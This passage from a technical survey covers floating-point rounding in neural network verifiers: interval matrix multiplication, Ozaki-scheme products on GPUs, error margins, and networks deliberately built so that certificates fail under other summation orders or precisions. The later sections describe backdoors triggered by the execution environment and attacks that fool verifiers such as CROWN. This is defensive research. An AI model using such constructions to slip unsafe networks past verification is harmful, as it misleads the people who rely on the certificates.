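The formula can overestimate the range because a·b isn't always the centre of the true range. For example, [0, 2]·[0, 2] is [0, 4], which has radius 2, but the formula gives ⟨1, 1⟩·⟨1, 1⟩ = ⟨1, 3⟩, or [−2, 4], which has radius 3. Rump proves that this factor of 1.5 in radius is the worst case, for matrices as well as single numbers. The overestimate is much smaller for narrow intervals. If the radii are at most fractions e and f of their centres, the factor is at most 1 + ef/(e + f), or 1.0000005 for e = f = 10^-6. The algorithm in *Efficient implementation of interval matrix multiplication* lowers the worst-case factor to 1.18 but needs nine matrix products.

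Back-substitution avoids this loss entirely, because the weights are exact. With S = 0 the formula becomes

⟨A, R⟩·W = ⟨A·W, R·|W|⟩

and, as Rump (2010) shows, this is an equality. In exact arithmetic, centres and radii therefore give the same coefficient intervals as GPUPoly's pairs of endpoints.

In floating point, the program also has to account for the rounding error in A·W. On a CPU, it computes that product twice, once rounding down and once rounding up, and computes the radius rounding up. This takes three library calls to multiply an interval matrix by exact weights and four to multiply two interval matrices. The rounding direction changes only twice in the whole computation, compared with 2n³ times when multiplying two n×n matrices one interval at a time.

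The centre-radius method is much faster than multiplying interval matrices entry by entry. In CPU timings from Rump's *Fast Interval Matrix Multiplication* (2011), for matrices of dimension 1,000, the entry-by-entry product of two interval matrices took 1,237 times as long as one ordinary product, and the centre-radius method took 4.7 times as long. When one factor was exact, the ratios were 716 and 3.4.

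### How PyRAT rounds

PyRAT stores endpoints, but it also uses ordinary matrix products. To multiply a box of neuron values by a weight matrix, it splits the weights into W⁺ and W⁻, as in the earlier formulas for matrix units, and computes each endpoint of the result from two products.

*Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* describes rounding each operation in the most pessimistic direction, so that every real result lies between two floating-point numbers. Lower sums therefore round down and upper sums round up. This accounts for the verifier's own rounding errors, and the resulting guarantee applies to the network in real arithmetic, not to its floating-point execution.

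The rule doesn't apply to GPU libraries, which always round to nearest, and PyRAT offers its sound mode only on the CPU. A sound GPU mode would need either custom code like GPUPoly's or a rounding-error margin added to each library product.

### A margin in place of directed rounding

Ozaki, Ogita and Mukunoki (2021), in *Interval Matrix Multiplication Using Fast Low-precision Arithmetic on GPU*, work out the second option. They compute the centre once, rounded to nearest, and add the margin n·u·|A|·|B| to the radius. This is the error limit from the previous section, applied to every entry of the product at once. For exact weights it gives

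⟨A, R⟩·W ⊆ ⟨nearest(A·W), (n·u·|A| + R)·|W|⟩

The margin and the old radius share one matrix product, so the GPU needs two library calls instead of the CPU's three. When both matrices are interval matrices, it needs three instead of four. The margin's conditions on overflow and underflow still apply.

The radius also comes from products rounded to nearest, so it could be slightly too small. Since all its terms are positive, its relative error is tiny, and Ozaki and colleagues correct for it by multiplying by

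1/(1 − (n + 1)·u)

and by 1 + 2u for each remaining operation. For n = 3,072 in single precision, the main factor is 1.00018. A program can therefore compute the centres in double precision and the radii in single, at the price of making the radii about 0.02% wider. This also reduces the memory for each coefficient from 16 bytes to 12. Rump, Ogita and colleagues (2016), in *Interval arithmetic with fixed rounding mode*, give similar corrections for individual interval operations, including versions for hardware that can only truncate, as early GPUs did.

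This 2×2 example applies the method in three-digit decimal arithmetic. The coefficients A have rows (1.25, −1.13) and (0.62, 2.04), and every entry has radius 0.01. The exact weights W have rows (0.813, −0.5) and (0.897, 0.3). Rounding to three digits has a relative error of at most u = 0.005, so n·u = 0.01.

For the top-left entry, the products 1.01625 and 1.01361 round to 1.02 and 1.01, so the computed centre is 0.01 instead of 0.00264. Its radius is

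(0.0125 + 0.01)·0.813 + (0.0113 + 0.01)·0.897 ≈ 0.0374

which the table rounds up to 0.038.

| Entry | Centre | Radius | Enclosure | Exact range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1, column 1 | 0.01 | 0.038 | [−0.028, 0.048] | [−0.0145, 0.0197] |
| Row 1, column 2 | −0.964 | 0.018 | [−0.982, −0.946] | [−0.972, −0.956] |
| Row 2, column 1 | 2.33 | 0.041 | [2.289, 2.371] | [2.3168, 2.3510] |
| Row 2, column 2 | 0.302 | 0.018 | [0.284, 0.320] | [0.294, 0.310] |

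Every enclosure contains the exact range. About half of each radius is margin, even in the second column, where no rounding happened, because the formula uses only the sizes of the numbers.

### Exact products from slices

Ozaki and colleagues can also avoid double-precision products altogether with the Ozaki scheme, described earlier, which splits numbers into short slices. To cut a slice from a number a, the program computes (σ + a) − σ for a large constant σ. The sum σ + a has no room for the low bits of a, so subtracting σ leaves only the leading bits. The remainder is exact, and the program slices it again.

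The slices are short enough that single precision can multiply and add them without rounding. With 7,000 terms per sum, a slice holds about 5 bits. The product of two slices has up to 10 bits, and adding 7,000 of them takes up to 13 more, so the total of 23 fits in single precision's 24. This holds for any order of addition, and also on half-precision matrix units that accumulate in single precision, because there are no extra bits to truncate. The program then adds the exact partial products in double precision and includes a margin for errors in those additions and in the products of the last slices, which it does not compute exactly.

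In the experiments, a Quadro RTX 5000 multiplied random interval matrices of dimension 7,000. The table gives the average radius of the result for three input widths. The first column gives results from a laptop CPU with directed rounding. The slice methods ran on matrix units.

| Largest relative radius of the inputs | CPU, directed rounding | GPU, double with margin | GPU, 5 slices | GPU, 7 slices |
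|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^-15 | 8.7·10^-12 | 3.5·10^-9 | 1.2·10^-5 | 4.4·10^-9 |
| 10^-9 | 4.45·10^-6 | 4.46·10^-6 | 1.6·10^-5 | 4.46·10^-6 |
| 10^-6 | 0.00445 | 0.00445 | 0.00446 | 0.00445 |
| Time | 9.4 s | 3.0 s | 2.3 s | 3.7 s |

For nearly exact inputs, the margin makes the result 400 times as wide as directed rounding does. At a relative input radius of 10^-9, the difference almost vanishes because the inputs' own uncertainty dominates. Five slices are too few at that radius, but at 10^-6 they are enough and take less time than the complete double-precision method with its margin. The number of slices can therefore match the accuracy the caller needs.

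Based on timings at nearby sizes, one double-precision product of dimension 7,000 would take about 2.2 seconds on that card, so the complete enclosure, including the margin, takes only about 40% longer.

A newer variant needs fewer low-precision products. *Ozaki Scheme II* (2025) scales both matrices to integers and computes their product modulo several small numbers. The remainders determine the result. For example, 23 is the only number from 0 to 104 that leaves remainders 2, 3 and 2 when divided by 3, 5 and 7. *Improved Scaling for Fast Mode of Ozaki Scheme II* (2026) reports that this method reaches 80.2 teraflops on NVIDIA's GH200, compared with 60.9 for cuBLAS's own double-precision product.

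To build an enclosure from an emulated matrix product, a verifier would need a proved limit on the error. *Error Analysis of Matrix Multiplication Emulation Using Ozaki-II Scheme* (2026) provides a deterministic analysis showing that accuracy falls when the entries of a matrix differ widely in size. However, *Ozaki 2.5* (2026) points out that the proved guarantees cover only the variant that rounds to nearest when converting to integers, while the version it describes as shipping uses truncation. A verifier's developers would have to check which variant they are calling.

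### What a verifier would gain

No published neural network verifier appears to use centre-radius products or the Ozaki scheme on a GPU. GEAR comes closest, as it applies margins to single inner products. But the method would suit back-substitution well, and a verifier could make it need even less computation.

Zhou and colleagues' rule lets a verifier keep ordinary coefficients if it lowers the constant of each bound enough to cover their errors. After the product A·W, each coefficient is off by at most the matching entry of n·u·|A|·|W|. Let the vector Z hold the largest possible size of each neuron output that these coefficients multiply. The constants then have to fall by

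n·u·|A|·(|W|·Z)

The brackets save a whole matrix product. |W|·Z is one vector for the layer, and multiplying |A| by it gives one number for each bound, so the program never has to form |A|·|W|. (It must round these sums up, and treat the multiplication by the ReLU slopes in the same way.)

The next table compares arithmetic time at peak throughput, as a multiple of the time for one single-precision product. The first row assumes custom code with two directed multiply-adds per weight. The other rows use the library, which on an H100 can run double-precision products on the matrix units about as fast as ordinary single-precision products.

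| Method, with double-precision coefficients | H100 | RTX 5090 |
|---|---|---|
| Two endpoints, rounded outward | 4 | 128 |
| Centre in double, radius in single | 2 | 65 |
| Ordinary coefficients, errors moved to the constant | 1 | 64 |

On an H100, the rigorous final pass for α,β-CROWN sketched in the previous section would therefore take about as long as a single-precision pass, instead of four times as long.

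Moving the errors to the constant could also make single precision usable. In the earlier 128-neuron example, GPUPoly's single-precision coefficient intervals grew about eightfold per layer until most contained zero. If the errors are moved to the constant instead, and the active neurons' outputs are at most 1, each hidden layer lowers the constant by about 0.004 and the input layer, with 784 pixels, lowers it by at most 0.05. The total stays below 0.1, while the perturbation lowers the bound by about 8.

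The improvement comes from using the known bounds on each neuron immediately, whereas an interval coefficient carries its uncertainty back through all the earlier weights as if no terms there could cancel. The example is idealised and nobody has tested the idea in a verifier of this kind, but it is consistent with Murray's finding that an additive allowance loses far fewer certificates than GPUPoly's widened products. The allowance here covers only the verifier's own rounding, unlike Murray's.

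### Murray's Gram iteration

Murray's certifier uses a matrix product with a proved margin for a different purpose, to compute an upper bound on each weight matrix's spectral norm. The spectral norm is the largest factor by which the matrix can stretch a vector. The Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries, is a simple upper bound but too loose. Gram iteration tightens it by repeatedly replacing a matrix M by MᵀM. Each step squares the spectral norm, so after k steps the program computes the Frobenius norm and takes k successive square roots.

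The matrix with 2 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere has spectral norm 2 and Frobenius norm √5 ≈ 2.236. After one step the diagonal is 4 and 1, and the bound is about 2.031. After two steps the diagonal is 16 and 1, and the bound is about 2.001.

Tobler and colleagues ran this iteration in exact fractions. Murray runs the products in double precision and bounds their error. Murray's Lemma 8.1 says that if A has p rows and q columns, and every entry of the computed product is finite, then

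‖computed − AᵀA‖ ≤ γₚ·F² + a·q

Here ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, F is an upper bound on ‖A‖, and a accounts for underflow in one dot product. Each entry of AᵀA is the dot product of two columns of A, so its rounding error is at most γₚ times the product of the columns' Euclidean norms. Combining these bounds over all entries shows that the norm of the error matrix is at most γₚ·‖A‖². The lemma replaces the matrix |Aᵀ|·|A| with a single number, which is enough because the certifier needs only a norm.

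After each product, the program rescales the matrix to prevent overflow, rounds it back to double precision and measures that rounding error too. When it undoes the steps at the end, it adds each error before taking the square root. Each square root halves the relative error. The bookkeeping uses exact fractions, but its work grows only with the number of matrix entries, while the work for the product grows with the cube of the dimension.

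Computing the norms for all the CIFAR-10 network's layers took 19.5 seconds on a laptop CPU. With exact fractions, the input layer alone took tens of hours. For the three image networks that Tobler and colleagues had used, the two methods' bounds have a relative difference of at most 3.5·10^-11.

Switching from fractions to double precision reduced the time for the input layer from tens of hours to minutes. Murray reduced it further, to seconds, by using M·Mᵀ instead of MᵀM. The layer's weight matrix M is 512×3,072, so M·Mᵀ is 512×512 rather than 3,072×3,072, and each later product needs 1/216 of the arithmetic.

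Murray proved both the lemma and the complete procedure in Rocq, a proof assistant that machine-checks each step. The proof covers every run that passes the program's checks, such as the one for finite entries, and takes some standard facts about spectral norms as axioms. The proof and all the margins in this section also assume that the library computes each entry as an ordinary dot product. The timings come from a separate Python program, which has no machine-checked proof.

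### When the library doesn't compute ordinary dot products

**Strassen's algorithm** multiplies two 2×2 matrices with seven multiplications instead of eight by adding entries before it multiplies them. Ozaki and colleagues explicitly exclude it, along with Winograd's variant, and a small example shows why. Let A have rows (1, 0) and (0, 2^24), and let B be the identity matrix, so the top-left entry of A·B is 1. Strassen's formula for that entry is

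(a₁₁ + a₂₂)(b₁₁ + b₂₂) + a₂₂(b₂₁ − b₁₁) − (a₁₁ + a₁₂)b₂₂ + (a₁₂ − a₂₂)(b₂₁ + b₂₂)

In single precision, 1 + 2^24 rounds to 2^24. The formula then gives 2^25 − 2^24 − 1 − 2^24 = −1. The margin for this entry is 2·2^-24, about 10^-7, but the error is 2. The large entry a₂₂ causes this error, although it affects neither the exact answer nor the margin. The margin does not cover Winograd convolutions for the same reason.

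**Reduced-precision inputs** cause smaller errors, but in far more ordinary networks. TF32 rounds the weight 1 + 2^-12 to 1. If a sum consists of n such weights, each multiplied by 1, its relative error is 2^-12, while the single-precision margin is n·2^-24. The margin is too small for any sum of fewer than 4,096 terms. Low precision is harmless when the program accounts for the rounding error, as Ozaki and colleagues do by adding it to the radius when they round some matrices to lower precision.

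**Truncating accumulation** can make the error exceed the margin by a modest factor. Suppose a V100's matrix unit adds four products of −1.9375·2^-24 to a running total of 1. It aligns the terms and drops the bits that don't fit, so all four products disappear and the result is 1. The error is 7.75·2^-24, but the margin for five terms is 5·2^-24. For ordinary additions with directed rounding, Rump replaces γₙ with γ₂ₙ. That larger bound would be enough here, but its proof doesn't cover a matrix unit that aligns several terms at once.

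A verifier's own code doesn't always determine which arithmetic it will use. Bayraktar (2025), a talk on NVIDIA's emulated matrix products, lists an environment variable that switches single-precision emulation on or off in cuBLAS, and announces that emulation will become the default after enough use. NVIDIA says the single-precision method splits numbers into bfloat16 pieces. The library has safeguards that return to the ordinary hardware in difficult cases, but a verifier that relies on margins should still set these options itself and record the library version.

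### Error bounds for real GPU programs

Two recent systems compute bounds on rounding error for unmodified GPU programs, and both depend on assumptions that a verifier would have to prove. Shi's testing tool uses a model of how the matrix unit adds. Shi calibrated the model for one type of matrix product on each GPU and compiler version, but assumed without calibration that it also holds for cuBLAS. The tool evaluates its bounds in double precision and enlarges them slightly to cover the error in that evaluation. Shi checked the enlargement against 100-digit arithmetic on sample inputs but did not prove that it is always sufficient.

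Yao and colleagues assume that the libraries round every operation to nearest, and they ignore rounding errors made in calculating the limits themselves. They calculate limits for each operation separately because they consider it impractical to carry them through a deep network. This is enough to settle a dispute about one operation, which is their purpose, but a verifier has to combine the errors of all the operations.

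Both systems can also use the smaller probabilistic limits mentioned earlier, which grow like √n instead of n because random errors mostly cancel. Yao and colleagues use a limit of about 4·√n·u·Σᵢ|xᵢ|, which under their model holds for one sum with probability at least 99.93%. For 4,096 terms, it is 16 times smaller than the worst-case limit. In their attack experiment, up to 12.6% of attempts on the language model Qwen3-8B succeeded within the worst-case limits. With the probabilistic limits, at most 2.4% succeeded, and the success rate for BERT-large fell to zero.

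A verifier computes many millions of sums, so a failure rate of 0.07% per sum would be far too high. Raising the factor from 4 to 9 reduces the probability of failure to below 10^-16 per sum. For long sums, the limit is still much smaller than the worst case.

Rounding on a fixed input isn't random, so the probability describes the model rather than the computation. Shi's tool therefore has a separate mode for fixed inputs that uses only worst-case limits.

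The random model can fail badly even on a simple sum. A single-precision sum that starts at 1 and adds 9,999 terms of 2^-24 stays at 1, because each addition lands exactly halfway between two representable numbers and rounds back down. The error is 9,999u, within the worst-case limit of 10,000u for 10,000 terms. The probabilistic limit is only 400u with a factor of 4 and 900u with a factor of 9. The factor would have to be about 100 to cover this sum, which would make the probabilistic limit as large as the worst-case one.

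## Networks built to expose summation order and precision

The outward rounding and error margins described so far mainly account for rounding errors in the verifier's own arithmetic. The deployed network also rounds, and the verifier may not know its order of operations or its precision. Szász and colleagues tested whether certificates still hold in that situation by building networks whose behaviour depends on how the hardware adds. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds enclose the output of the real-number network, from practical soundness, where the bounds enclose every output that the deployed network can produce. Outward rounding gives theoretical soundness, but their networks show that it doesn't give practical soundness.

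### A neuron that reveals the arithmetic

The key component is a detector neuron, which computes a sum such as ω + 1 − ω. The constant ω is so large that adding 1 to it may have no effect. In real arithmetic the neuron always outputs 1, but in floating point its output depends on the format and on the order of the additions. Three terms can be added in three essentially different orders, and the table shows the result of each for ω = 2^25.

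| Order | Single, to nearest | Double, to nearest | Single, outward rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| (ω + 1) − ω | 0 | 1 | [0, 4] |
| (1 − ω) + ω | 0 | 1 | [0, 2] |
| (ω − ω) + 1 | 1 | 1 | [1, 1] |

In the first row, the single- and double-precision results differ. In the "single" column, one summation order gives a different result from the other two. With ω = 2^54, the same differences between orders appear in double precision.

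Proposition 6.1 of Szász and colleagues states that interval evaluation with outward rounding encloses the real-number result, whatever order it uses. The last column illustrates this, as all three intervals contain 1.

An interval computed in one summation order need not contain the floating-point result of another (Proposition 6.2). A verifier that uses the third order gets [1, 1], while a device that uses the first returns 0. Every operation in the verifier's calculation is exact, so outward rounding does not widen the interval.

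Checking every order separately is infeasible for sums of realistic length. Ten terms can be summed in 34,459,425 different orders, and a neuron often has hundreds of inputs. Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness is significantly harder to compute than theoretical soundness.

### From a detector to a backdoor

A backdoor is a hidden part of a network that changes its classifications only when a trigger is present. In *Fooling A Complete Neural Network Verifier*, Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021) put the trigger in the input image. Szász and colleagues reused their construction in an MNIST digit classifier but made the execution environment the trigger, so the same image can be classified correctly on one machine and incorrectly on another.

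A simplified version shows why a verifier can miss this. Suppose the clean network gives the correct class a score of 9 and another class a score of 4. Let d be the detector's output, and add 10·(1 − d) to the second score. The scores stay the same if d is 1, but if d is 0, the second score rises to 14 and the network picks the wrong class.

A verifier that computes d = 1 analyzes only the clean network and can certify it, while one that computes d = 0 analyzes the network with the backdoor active. With the interval [0, 4], the second score could be as high as 14, so the verifier does not certify the network. A verifier can therefore "catch" an attack without identifying the backdoor, as long as it allows for the value that the deployed detector produces.

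### Which attacks the verifiers caught

Szász and colleagues tested verifiers against one attack based on precision and three based on summation order. Two of the verifiers run on GPUs: β-CROWN, in 64-bit arithmetic, and MN-BaB, a branch-and-bound verifier that can use constraints on several neurons at once. Both detected the first summation-order attack but missed the other two and the precision attack.

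DeepPoly, run in 64-bit arithmetic on a CPU, did slightly better because it also caught the second summation-order attack. Its outward rounding may have helped, since β-CROWN rounds to nearest, but the two programs can also add in different orders, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of rounding. It does show that outward rounding alone was not enough.

A 64-bit verifier can miss a precision attack because it correctly computes ω + 1 − ω as 1, while the single-precision network rounds the 1 away. Turning on α,β-CROWN's double-precision option to reduce rounding errors therefore does not protect against such a network.

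Whether a verifier catches an order attack probably depends on the order in which it adds the terms. It catches the attack if that order loses the 1 or widens the interval enough to include 0, and misses it otherwise. Catching one order attack is therefore no evidence that the verifier will catch the next, since an attacker who knows its order can rearrange the terms.

### GPUPoly's multiply-add, worked by hand

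The tests did not include GPUPoly, although it has the strongest claim of any GPU tool in this area. Müller and colleagues describe it as "capturing all results possible under different rounding modes and orders of execution".

The claim can be checked on a single sum. This example is a hand calculation from the published multiply-add rule, not a published result or a run of the tool. A first-layer neuron has 514 inputs, all fixed at 1. The first 512 weights are 1, and the last two are 2^53 and −2^53, so the exact result is 512.

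GPUPoly's rule moves each product one floating-point number outward and then adds it with directed rounding. In double precision, adding the terms in the order just given produces these totals:

| Term | After the step outward | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 512 ones | [1 − 2^-53, 1 + 2^-52] each | 512, give or take about 2·10^-11 |
| 2^53 | [2^53 − 1, 2^53 + 2] | [2^53 + 510, 2^53 + 516] |
| −2^53 | [−2^53 − 2, −2^53 + 1] | [508, 517] |

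In the second row, the lower total is just under 2^53 + 511. Double precision can represent only even integers between 2^53 and 2^54, so the total rounds down to 2^53 + 510. The upper total is just over 2^53 + 514 and rounds up to 2^53 + 516. The last step is exact at both ends.

Suppose the network runs in double precision on a device that adds 2^53 first. The next number above 2^53 is 2^53 + 2, so adding 1 lands exactly halfway between the two, and the tie rounds back to 2^53. After this happens 512 times, subtracting 2^53 gives 0, far outside [508, 517]. If the device rounds upward instead, each 1 raises the total by 2 and the result is 1,024, which is also outside the interval.

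The step outward fails because it scales with the term being added, while the error of an addition depends on the size of the running total. It widens a term of 1 by about 10^-16, but when the running total is 2^53, the error is 1. Miné's fuller rule, which widens both operands of each addition, would not help either. In the same order, it widens the result by only about 6 on each side, because it is designed for a program whose order of operations is known.

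The calculation doesn't require GPUPoly to add from first to last, because any method of adding must combine some two terms first. An attacker who knows which two can give them the weights 2^53 and −2^53, which cancel immediately. If GPUPoly then adds the ones, its interval is about [509, 515], and a device that adds in another order can still return 0. In single precision, 2^24 replaces 2^53, and the original order again gives [508, 517].

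This is a counterexample to the claim that the multiply-add covers every summation order, but it doesn't demonstrate a false certificate. That would require building a complete network around such a neuron, finding the order that GPUPoly uses on a given GPU, and running both the network and GPUPoly. The calculation doesn't affect the guarantee for the real-number network, because 512 lies inside every interval. Ordinary trained networks don't contain pairs of weights like these.

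### Who needs the stronger guarantee

One can defend the tested verifiers by arguing that their certificates concern the network in real arithmetic, and that the backdoored network is robust there. This defense is fair if the documentation says the certificates apply to real arithmetic, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether the program on their machine is safe.

The stronger guarantee matters most when someone uses a verifier to decide whether to accept a network from an untrusted supplier, as Murray's networks with added biases showed. Jia and Rinard (2020) had already considered that situation in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*.

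The first attack targeted MIPVerify, a verifier that computes the minimum score difference with an optimization solver, and left the trained weights unchanged. It adjusted the brightness of 32 MNIST and 32 CIFAR-10 images until the network was only just robust according to the verifier, then searched for small perturbations for which rounding changed the classification. The attack succeeded in 82 of 320 cases across five PyTorch implementations.

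CROWN resisted that attack because its bounds were too loose to certify any of the adjusted MNIST images. Jia and Rinard therefore built a network to attack CROWN. One neuron has a bias that makes its largest possible input exactly zero, so in real arithmetic its ReLU always outputs 0 and the competing class, which has a constant score of 10^-7, always wins. CROWN certified the network, but rounding could push the neuron's output above 10^-7, and Jia and Rinard found inputs that changed the class in all five implementations. Unlike the detector networks, this one can be built without knowing the summation order.

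### Following the network's order

Szász and colleagues acknowledge that a verifier can use the deployed network's summation order if that order is fixed and known. In the 514-term example, suppose the verifier applies GPUPoly's rule starting with 2^53, then adds the ones, and subtracts 2^53 last. The lower total stays at 2^53 − 1 while the upper total rises by 2 for every 1 added. The final interval, [−3, 1027], contains the device's results under both nearest and upward rounding.

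The summation order is hard to determine and to keep fixed. Yao and colleagues point to FPRev, a tool that recovers summation orders from measurements on different hardware and software. But ordinary GPU libraries don't keep the order fixed, and reproducible ones are slower and take more engineering effort. A certificate that depends on one order should therefore list the GPU, library version and settings for which it holds. Jia and Rinard similarly ask developers of sound verifiers to state which implementations their results cover.

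Knowing the summation order helps only with forward interval propagation, which gives loose bounds, because the sums in back-substitution differ from the network's. A verifier that uses back-substitution to get tighter bounds has to account for the network's rounding separately.

Another approach is to verify the program that runs the network. *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) points out that common formats for exchanging networks hide details such as number types and numerical optimizations. Its example is SoftSign, an activation function that never decreases in real arithmetic but sometimes does in single precision. Software verifiers can reason about such code, but earlier attempts to use them on neural networks had mixed results. According to Murray, these tools solve few of the problems in one benchmark, which goes up to 170,000 parameters.

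### A margin that covers every order

The γₙ limit on rounding error offers a way to cover all summation orders at once. The verifier must apply it to the sum that the *network* executes, in the network's precision. For a neuron with n inputs, let the executed value differ from the exact weighted sum of its inputs by e. Then

|e| ≤ γₙ₊₁·(Σᵢ|wᵢ|·Zᵢ + |b|)

where Zᵢ is the largest possible size of the i-th input during execution and b is the bias. Back-substitution can treat e as an additional unknown. If the neuron has coefficient a in a lower bound, the verifier lowers the bound's constant by |a| times this limit and continues. (As before, it needs a small allowance for underflow and a check that nothing overflows.)

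The limit depends on the sum of absolute values, which no partial sum can greatly exceed in any summation order, so it works where GPUPoly's step fails.

For the 514-term example, the margin is about 1,028, so the executed result lies between −516 and 1,540. This interval contains 0 and every other result that rounding to nearest can give, and it is about twice as wide as the interval obtained by following the known order. For the three-term detector with ω = 2^25 in single precision, the margin is 12, so the range is [−11, 13], which prevents certification of the simplified backdoored network.

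Ordinary networks lose far less. In the earlier idealised network with 128 neurons per layer, this margin is about as small as the one for the verifier's own rounding. Murray's certifier, which uses the same principle, rejected all 598 certificates that Murray had refuted for the networks with large added biases. It certified nothing at all on those networks at the usual radii.

The loss grows with the length of the sums. Murray trained classifiers for HIGGS, a particle-physics dataset, with hidden layers of 128 to 1,024 neurons. When the certifier ignored the network's rounding, it could certify about 82.5% of inputs at every width. Allowing for single-precision execution reduced this by 0.42 percentage points for the narrowest network and 5.93 for the widest. Using measurements from a double-precision run recovered 77% to 83% of that loss.

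Murray's check also doesn't require the network to add terms in the same order for the original and perturbed inputs. It accounts for rounding separately for each input, so one could run on a laptop and the other on a server, provided both runs satisfy the same error model. The error bound holds for every order, but the machine-checked proof covers only addition from first to last, which is a gap that matters for GPUs.

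A margin that allows for every summation order still doesn't cover every algorithm. The standard limit excludes Winograd convolution, which was the easiest of the five implementations for Jia and Rinard to attack. Their attack succeeded on 25 of 32 CIFAR-10 images with Winograd, compared with 6 or 7 with the other two GPU methods.

Quantization can make the result independent of summation order. Jia and Rinard suggest restricting activations to multiples of one step size and weights to multiples of another. Every exact sum of products is then a multiple of the product of the two step sizes. If that product is more than twice the largest possible rounding error, rounding the computed sum to the nearest multiple recovers the exact result, whatever order the hardware added the terms in.
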